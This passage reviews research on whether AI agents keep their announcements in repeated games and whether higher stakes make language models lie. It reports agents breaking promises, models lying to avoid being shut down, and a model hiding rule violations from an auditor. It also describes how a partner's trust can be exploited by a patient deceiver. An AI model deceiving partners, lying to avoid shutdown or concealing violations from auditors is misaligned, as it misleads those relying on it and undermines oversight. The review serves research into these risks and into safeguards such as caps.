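In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied promises instead of advice. Groups of five AI agents played six games for ten rounds each. In every round, the agents planned privately, announced what they would do, and then acted. The researchers tested GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6, running each combination of models and game 20 times.

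The results show that a player's record in one kind of decision can be a poor guide to its behavior in another. When all five players were copies of Claude Opus 4.6, they kept all 1,000 of their announcements in a game where the reward depended on the group's lowest effort. They broke 62% of their announcements in a game where one player had to give up some reward or everyone would lose. A listener who raised the cap after the first game would have risked too much in the second.

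In most games, agents broke their word less often over time or at a steady rate. The only clear increase came from GPT-5.2 in the game that needed a volunteer, where broken announcements rose from 10% in the first round to between 33% and 38% by the fifth. The payoffs were the same in every round, so a larger prize can't explain the change. Some broken announcements helped the group. In a game about splitting a restaurant bill, Llama agents usually said they would order the expensive meal and then ordered the cheap one, which left the whole group better off.

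Models can also be more honest than their incentives suggest. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in Crawford and Sobel's game, where the advisor wants the listener to choose a somewhat higher number than the true one. By one measure, the models revealed 1.8 to 4.5 times as much information as the theory predicts. They typically reported the true number plus their bias, so a listener who knows the bias can subtract it. Telling the models to maximise their own payoff made almost no difference.

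When the researchers told the reasoning models how many ranges to use, the models could often give the vague answers that the theory predicts, so they were capable of being more strategic. Each piece of advice was a separate game, so the models had no reputation to build. The contrast with the Confidence Game makes it hard to choose one figure for the share of AI advisors that are honest, and the value of a cap depends heavily on that share.

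### Do higher stakes make models lie more?

A few experiments varied the stakes directly. *Lying to Win* (2026) changed what a model stood to lose in a game. No model lied when there was no threat. When losing meant being shut down, Gemini 2.5 Flash lied in 27% of games and Qwen 3 235B in 42%, while GPT-4o never lied. The stakes were the model's own, however, and the games didn't involve repeated advice.

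*Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) describes a ten-round prisoners' dilemma in which the researchers multiplied every payoff by the same factor. This makes one whole game more important than another, but doesn't make any round more important than the others in the same game. In standard theory, this scaling shouldn't affect how anyone plays.

Evidence from single conversations is mixed. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) examines how deception by Llama 3.3 70B varies with the stakes of a situation. In tests where the model could hide a possible rule violation from an auditor, it was more likely to report the larger violations. Other tests gave different patterns, and the paper calls the relationship "still very unclear".

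Unlike Ettinger and Jehiel's experiment with students in Paris, none of these experiments involves repeated advice on a series of decisions in which one is known to have much higher stakes than the rest. So they don't show whether language models would wait until that decision to lie, or whether capping its stakes would make them lie sooner.

*Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) gives some evidence that more capable models check a partner's work less when the partner has been reliable. For Claude Opus, the measure of checking was 1.33 with a partner who never failed and 2.51 with one who was reliable for three games and then failed twice. Some smaller models formed little trust in the first place. An AI listener that checks less after a run of good results gives a patient deceiver the same opening as the trusting students did. A cap that the listener can't raise on its own would still limit the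 loss.
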